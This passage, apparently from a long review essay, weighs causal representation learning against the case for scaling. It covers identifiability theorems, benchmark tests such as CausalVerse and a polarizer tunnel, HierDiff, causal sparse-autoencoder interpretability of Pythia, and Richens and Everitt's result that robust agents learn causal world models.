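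The sparsity theorem behind this example supports the first half of the definition. If its assumptions hold, line thickness is not mixed up with angle. People named the variables after looking at the images, and few would have listed "upper width" beforehand. The theorem also does not determine the scale, so equal steps in the recovered variable need not be equal steps in thickness.

In his introductory lecture, Zhang interpreted the three variables from a pedestrian video as movement in two directions and size. They were easy to name because the video contained three familiar quantities to find. The dataset's makers had set each outline's vertical position, horizontal position and scale from measured values.

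Latent variables are harder to interpret when they can be recovered only as a block. On PACS, 60 of iMSDA's 64 latent variables belong to the invariant part, where the model represents an image's content. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any one of those 60 has a meaning of its own. It guarantees individual recovery only for the four changing variables, which describe style.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning*, treat human concepts as a second causal model whose variables need not coincide with the factors that generated the data. They prove that once someone has matched each concept to a whole block, the remaining freedom inside the blocks does not change the predicted effects of intervening on the concepts. A block can therefore have a stable meaning even when its coordinates do not. But the proof assumes this matching, which identifiability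 does not provide.

### Tests with known answers

Checking whether a method has found the true hidden variables requires a system where those variables are already known. For their test, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizing filters between them. The five hidden variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained on the correct values can predict all five from the images, so the images contain enough information to recover them.

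The team tried three methods from different branches of the field, and all three failed. One needs data from interventions on each hidden variable in turn, which the team supplied, with 60,000 images in total. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.285 with the true variables. When the team replaced the camera images with ones from a noise-free simulator, the correlation rose to 0.891. They conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise, which its theory largely does not account for.

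Another method compares two views of the same scene. It learned the colours but could not extract a filter's angle from the image, even when the second view was an almost exact reading of that angle. A third method, which uses sequences and records of interventions, did badly on both real and simulated data.

None of these methods came from Zhang's group. The researchers chose the causal relations among the five variables themselves, so the experiment mainly tests assumptions about mixing. Two of the methods also failed on simulated data, so poor training may partly explain their failure. Still, the tunnel is much simpler than a hospital or a street, and we have little reason to expect a method that fails there to work elsewhere.

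Zhang's group ran a test that included their own work. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, created about 200,000 realistic simulated images, along with videos, in 24 scenes whose causal variables they knew. They report two scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) shows how well single recovered variables match single true ones, and R² shows how much of the true variables' variation the recovered block as a whole can explain. A perfect method scores 1 on both. These are averages over three scenes of physical processes:

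| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with the right answers | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| iMSDA | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

iMSDA had the best MCC of the methods that worked without the answers. Its scores also show how the two aims of Zhang's programme can come apart. The recovered variables jointly contained most of the information, which may be enough for prediction, but individually they were poor matches for the true causes, and interpretation depends on those matches.

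The scenes had only four views, too few to satisfy iMSDA's theorem. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of one scene with enough views, the MCC clearly improved, as the theory predicts. In another experiment, wrong domain labels lowered R² to −6.8, far worse than the score for always guessing the average. Users therefore need to know where one domain ends and the next begins, which is often unclear outside a benchmark.

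On video, no method had an MCC above 0.26, including CaRiNG and the 2022 method based on time delays. CaRiNG, a later method from the group, drops the doubtful assumption that mixing is invertible and uses earlier frames to help fill in what is hidden in the current one. It scored about 0.23 on falling objects and 0.22 on a robot scene, so relaxing that assumption did not by itself solve the problem.

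The group has nevertheless continued to weaken the assumptions. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, recover the full causal graph, including the directions of its arrows. Several hidden mechanisms may change at once, and nobody has to know which ones. However, the method restricts how the latent variables influence one another, for example by assuming that each is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. In such a model, the learner can identify a variable with no effects of its own from the third derivatives of the log density. It then removes that variable and repeats the search. In the fever example, the infection and the drug would now each be recovered without mixing in other variables, though the recovered fever variable might still contain some of both.

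This result answers the objection that earlier theorems relied on unrealistic experiments or stopped short of causal direction. It doesn't help with noisy cameras or a shortage of domains, because it still assumes invertible mixing and usually needs even more domains than the 2024 theorem. Ng and colleagues also tested it only in simulations. Gamella and colleagues argue that the field has responded to its lack of applications mainly by relaxing assumptions, and that reliable implementations matter just as much. Zhang's group has since moved some way in that direction. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) say that researchers have concentrated on causal constraints and neglected training tasks, such as reconstructing an image or predicting a missing part of it. In their experiments on CausalVerse, how much the constraints helped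 depended strongly on the choice of task.

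## From 2023: large models and the case for scale

Simple training tasks, such as predicting the next word, have produced far more capable systems than causal constraints have. Supporters of scale expect this to continue. They think a model with enough parameters, computation and varied data will become robust and form useful representations without anyone specifying mechanisms or hidden causes.

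Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has held this view since 2017. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he listed the few things he thinks matter, including the amount of computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, and an objective that keeps working as models grow. He thinks new techniques matter very little. He said that the computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" made basically the same argument. But Sutton doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a system with the core of human learning would not need so much data and computation. Amodei accepted that the difference in efficiency is a puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter.

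Amodei's main evidence is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalized poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could continue a list of house sizes and prices by doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact task. He expects reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards, to generalize better in the same way as developers widen the range of tasks.

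Models trained this way have become very capable. Amodei said they had gone from the level of a good high-school student to doing PhD-level and professional work, and that they were writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. They have improved since then.

### Does scale produce robustness?

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision model from Meta with 7 billion parameters that learned from images without human labels. The team trained a simple classifier on the model's output, using a standard set of photographs, and tested it on harder images. Compared with the previous version, accuracy rose by about 10 points on artistic renditions, 6 points on sketches and 13 points on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult examples. Scale was only part of the reason, since the team also selected the data carefully and had to fix a fault that appeared in large models during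 long training runs.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues measured how often corruptions, changes of style and other disturbances caused errors in 36 vision models. A tenfold increase in model size reduced this rate by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data reduced it by 3.2%. But some models trained on well-chosen data outperformed others trained on much more data, and the team concluded that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than raw scale.

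Large image generators show a similar strength. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) tested them on estimating depth, outlining objects and counting, without training them for these tasks. Specialist models were more accurate on familiar data, but the generators were often more robust under distribution shift. Some theory also supports such results. For a simplified language-model architecture, *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives a bound in which the largest tolerable shift grows with the square root of the model's capacity, so doubling the tolerable shift takes four times the capacity. Tests on 21 real models agreed with the general trend, though very deep models showed diminishing returns.

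It is hard to tell how much of this is generalization, because a model trained on the web has probably seen many sketches, so a test on sketches may not involve a new domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by building large training sets of only photographs or only renditions from web images. It concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) found that even methods designed for new domains do well mainly on images that the pretrained model already represented well.

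A supporter of scale can reply that the approach is meant to work this way, since a model trained on every style will not encounter a shift in style. That reply is reasonable for sketches but much weaker for a new hospital, whose records are not on the web.

The results are more mixed where data are scarce or specialized. Generative classifiers model P(X | Y), the direction that Zhang would call causal when the label produces the image. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that larger generative classifiers did better under shift on satellite images and online comments. On Camelyon17, which has tissue images from several hospitals, a small model did significantly better in the new domain than one 5.5 times its size, probably because the larger one overfitted. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) found that on several datasets with natural shifts, more training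 data made neural networks better on familiar data but worse on shifted data when the researchers chose between models by their accuracy on familiar data, as people usually do.

### What Zhang claims for generative AI

By 2026 Zhang was presenting causal learning as useful for systems trained on prediction. According to the abstract of his ICML talk that year, *Causal representation learning, causal generative AI, and beyond*, recovering hidden causes "can directly benefit generative AI". Its examples are generating and editing images, and "extrapolative data generation", which means producing data beyond the range of the training set.

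Lingjing Kong, a graduate student in Zhang's group, gives an example in Johnson's *Peacocks Eating Ice Cream* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon news story. He says a model may struggle to draw a peacock eating ice cream because the combination may never have occurred in its training data. People can imagine it easily, so Kong expects the data to have some structure that makes this possible. He wants to "build this structure into the large machine learning model".

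Zhang's remarks in the story were about scientific discovery, where "we always care about hidden causes," he told Johnson, giving viruses and gravitational waves as examples. His "dream" is an automated platform that takes in data and proposes what entities should exist, how to measure them and how to manipulate them. Both he and Kong want to add causal structure to large models or use it alongside them, and neither said in the story that scaling had failed.

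Biwei Huang, who led the 2019 work on finding changed mechanisms, is more skeptical of scaling. She founded Aether AI, a company that builds causal models for robots and raised $20 million in June 2026. In the company's announcement (Aether AI, 2026), she said that "the next leap in AI will come not from scaling existing architectures". The company reports that its methods improved data efficiency by 20–30% on selected manipulation tasks. The Next Web's *The bet against bigger models* points out that $20 million is very little compared with the billions going into rival laboratories.

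These are Huang's views, but Zhang has ties to the company. Its announcement lists him as an adviser, and his research group, now called the CMU CLeaR-Aether Group, describes itself as "partly supported by Aether AI". He therefore has an interest in people believing that causal methods offer something scale does not. That is a reason to look closely at how the group interprets its experiments, though not to dismiss its theorems, which anyone can check.

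### A peacock eating rice

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), with Zhang as last author, developed a theory from the peacock example in *Learning by Analogy*. The team came from Carnegie Mellon, Amazon and MBZUAI. They assume that an image is generated in levels. The words of a description determine high-level concepts such as "peacock" and "rice". These produce low-level concepts such as a beak, wings and a colourful tail, which produce the pixels.

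Suppose the training images show peacocks, rice, and chickens eating rice, but never a peacock eating rice. Pecking depends on a beak and some rice, and the model can learn that mechanism from the chickens. It can learn the tail from ordinary pictures of peacocks. The training images then already show every mechanism the new scene needs.

The theorem makes this exact. Let d be the new combination of concepts, and let supp(parents of z | d) be the set of values that the direct causes of a hidden variable z can take under d. The model can generate d correctly if, for every z, there is some combination d′ in the training data with

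supp(parents of z | d) ⊆ supp(parents of z | d′).

The important detail is that d′ may be different for each z. Chickens can supply one mechanism and peacocks another.

The theorem would guarantee nothing if the way a bird pecks also depended on its tail, because pictures of chickens would not cover a peacock's tail and beak together with rice. It would also guarantee nothing for a pelican, whose beak is outside the range of chicken beaks. A mechanism with few direct causes is easier to cover, so sparse graphs allow more new combinations. Minimal changes also help. Here that means chickens and peacocks differ in only a few low-level concepts, so most of what the model learned from one applies to the other.

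A second theorem gives conditions under which pairs of images and descriptions identify the hidden concepts. The conditions include invertibility and enough variation at each level, as in the group's earlier work. They also rule out direct influences between concepts on the same level, which Kong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

To apply the theory, the team modified a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise from it in many steps. The early steps determine the overall content and the later ones fill in detail, so their version, HierDiff, starts with the whole prompt and gradually shifts to three descriptions that cover parts of the scene in more detail. A language model writes these descriptions. As a substitute for a sparse graph, a penalty during training discourages them from influencing the same area of the image.

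On a benchmark of 1,065 complicated prompts, HierDiff scored 79.28. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model it started from, scored 63.18, and ELLA, an earlier method for following detailed prompts, scored 74.91. A larger version of HierDiff with 4.8 billion parameters scored 84.9, almost the same as the best competing model, which scored 84.8.

The team also tested HierDiff without its two additions, the gradual shift in descriptions and the sparsity penalty:

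| What the score measures | ELLA | HierDiff without either addition | Full HierDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 84.03 | 85.15 | 85.77 |
| Objects | 84.61 | 84.95 | 85.15 |
| Attributes | 83.48 | 86.31 | 86.98 |
| Relations | 84.03 | 86.29 | 86.82 |
| Other | 80.79 | 85.64 | 87.77 |

In every row, more than 60% of the gain over ELLA appeared before the team added anything from the causal theory. That part of the gain presumably comes from the rest of the training set-up, such as the new dataset. Removing only the sparsity penalty lowered the score for the whole scene to 83.09 but slightly raised the scores for objects and relations, to 86.44 and 87.14.

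The benchmark also doesn't test the theorem's central claim, because nobody checked that the benchmark's combinations were missing from the training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of web images, which may well have included many kinds of birds eating. HierDiff is a useful improvement to a large model, but its results are weak evidence that the improvement comes from recovering causes.

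### Looking for causes inside a language model

Zhang's group has also begun to work on interpretability in the other sense, explaining what happens inside a trained network. A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. People can rarely interpret a single activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts this list into features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the list from them. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

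Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, see two main gaps in this approach. It treats each feature in isolation, and it offers no guarantee that another run wouldn't find different features that fit equally well. Their model adds relations between features:

x_t = A z_t, with z_t = Σ_τ B_τ z_(t−τ) + M z_t + noise.

Here x_t holds the activations at token t and z_t holds the features. The matrix B_τ describes how features influence other features τ tokens later, and M describes relations within the same token. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and non-zero entries in B and M. It also pushes the noise terms towards independent Laplace distributions, since Gaussian noise would bring back the rotation problem.

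If the relations are sparse enough and the features vary enough, the data determine the features up to order and scale. This result requires everything to be linear, which a language model is not, but Song and colleagues defend linearity as a workable approximation. It also greatly reduces the computation needed. On simulated data, the method handled 1,024 variables, and the recovered variables had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. An earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 variables.

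They then trained it on activations from Pythia-160m, a very small language model by current standards. In American legal texts, it found that a feature for "appeals" tends to lead to one for "affirmed", as when a higher court confirms a decision. To measure how clearly such a relation stood out, the team divided its coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The score was 19.95 for legal text, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder followed by a regression. For email, the scores were 2.66 and 0.74. Part of this advantage is built in, because the method pushes most coefficients to zero, which shrinks the standard deviation. On standard tests of the features, the method did about as well as existing autoencoders, as the team had expected.

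The guarantee also doesn't cover the main examples, because it requires an invertible map between activations and features. Those examples use 3,072 features for 768 activations, and no linear map from 3,072 numbers to 768 is invertible.

These relations may not be causal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that observing a network establishes only associations, and that claims about effects need interventions, such as switching off a component and seeing how the output changes. By that standard, the link from "appeals" to "affirmed" is only an association unless the linear model is right. Joshi and colleagues see a role for causal representation learning because it specifies which variables researchers can recover from the activations, and under what assumptions.

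In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, a later paper from Zhang's group, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study what a learner can recover under weaker assumptions, requiring neither linearity nor several domains. Suppose an infection affects both a chest X-ray and a blood test, a broken rib affects only the X-ray, and diet affects only the blood test. Their theorem guarantees that the recovered version of infection doesn't mix with the broken rib or diet, and that those two don't mix with each other. If the patient's age also affected both measurements, age and infection might still be mixed together. With enough measurements that depend on different sets of causes, the learner can separate every hidden variable.

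The theorem still assumes a smooth, invertible mapping that varies enough from one data point to another. Among the models that fit, the learner must choose one with few links between hidden and measured variables. Sparse autoencoders instead limit how many features are active at once. Zheng and colleagues modified three kinds of image generator to penalize these links and tested them on three datasets with known factors. The penalty improved 16 of 18 scores for how cleanly the model separated the factors, though many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Zheng and colleagues leave large models to future work.

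### Do the two views conflict?

The organizers of *Causality in the Age of AI Scaling*, a workshop in May 2026, asked whether causal abilities can "emerge from scale alone" and, if not, what explicit causal modelling can add. Richens and Everitt (2024), two researchers at Google DeepMind, had already settled part of this question. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

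The two hospitals show how the proof works. An agent sees a patient's test result and decides whether to treat. It scores one point for treating an ill patient or leaving a healthy one untreated. Somebody sets the disease rate q from outside and tells the agent its value. After a positive test, the best policy is to treat if 0.8q exceeds 0.1(1 − q), which means q is above 1/9. After a negative test, the best policy is to treat if 0.2q exceeds 0.9(1 − q), which means q is above 9/11.

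An observer who knows nothing about the test can work out its accuracy from these two switching points. Let a and b be the shares of ill and healthy patients who test positive. The switching points imply that a / b = 8 and (1 − b) / (1 − a) = 9/2, and the only solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. The observer can also infer that the disease causes the test result. If the result caused the disease, setting the disease rate from outside would break the link between them, and the agent would switch at q = 1/2 whatever the result.

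The general theorem covers almost all decision problems in which the agent's choice doesn't affect its environment and the best choice depends on the distribution. The shifts are interventions on any of the environment's variables, and random mixtures of these interventions. Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt measure regret, the gap in expected score between the agent and the best possible policy. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

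This supports Zhang's belief that causal knowledge is valuable for adaptation, and is compatible with his example of Pavlov's dog, which manages without such knowledge because it faces only one routine. But the theorem applies "regardless of how the agent is trained", so it would cover both a network with a causal graph built in and a large network that became robust through prediction and rewards alone. It also doesn't show that the large network would keep each mechanism in a separate part that people could read. The observer in the example learned about the test by watching the agent's decisions under many disease rates, without looking inside it.

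It also doesn't guarantee that scale will succeed. Richens and Everitt warn that a simple reward signal may not be enough, because no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. More varied data might help, but more data of the same kind wouldn't, just as more data from one distribution couldn't expose the rotated pair of Gaussian causes. Amodei and Zhang want much the same thing on this point, since Amodei's recipe includes broad data and Zhang's theorems require many different distributions. Zheng and colleagues argue that massive datasets make identifiability more relevant in practice, because its guarantees describe what happens as data become unlimited.

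The theorem covers a far wider range of shifts than any real system faces, but it leaves out selection, as at the specialist clinic. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of the causal model. In *CausaLab* (2026), GPT and Qwen language models could observe and intervene on small simulated systems before making predictions. Even with three or four variables, they often predicted well although their experiments left more than one causal model possible. Extra observations often improved their predictions, but only combining observations with interventions consistently helped them recover the causal graph.
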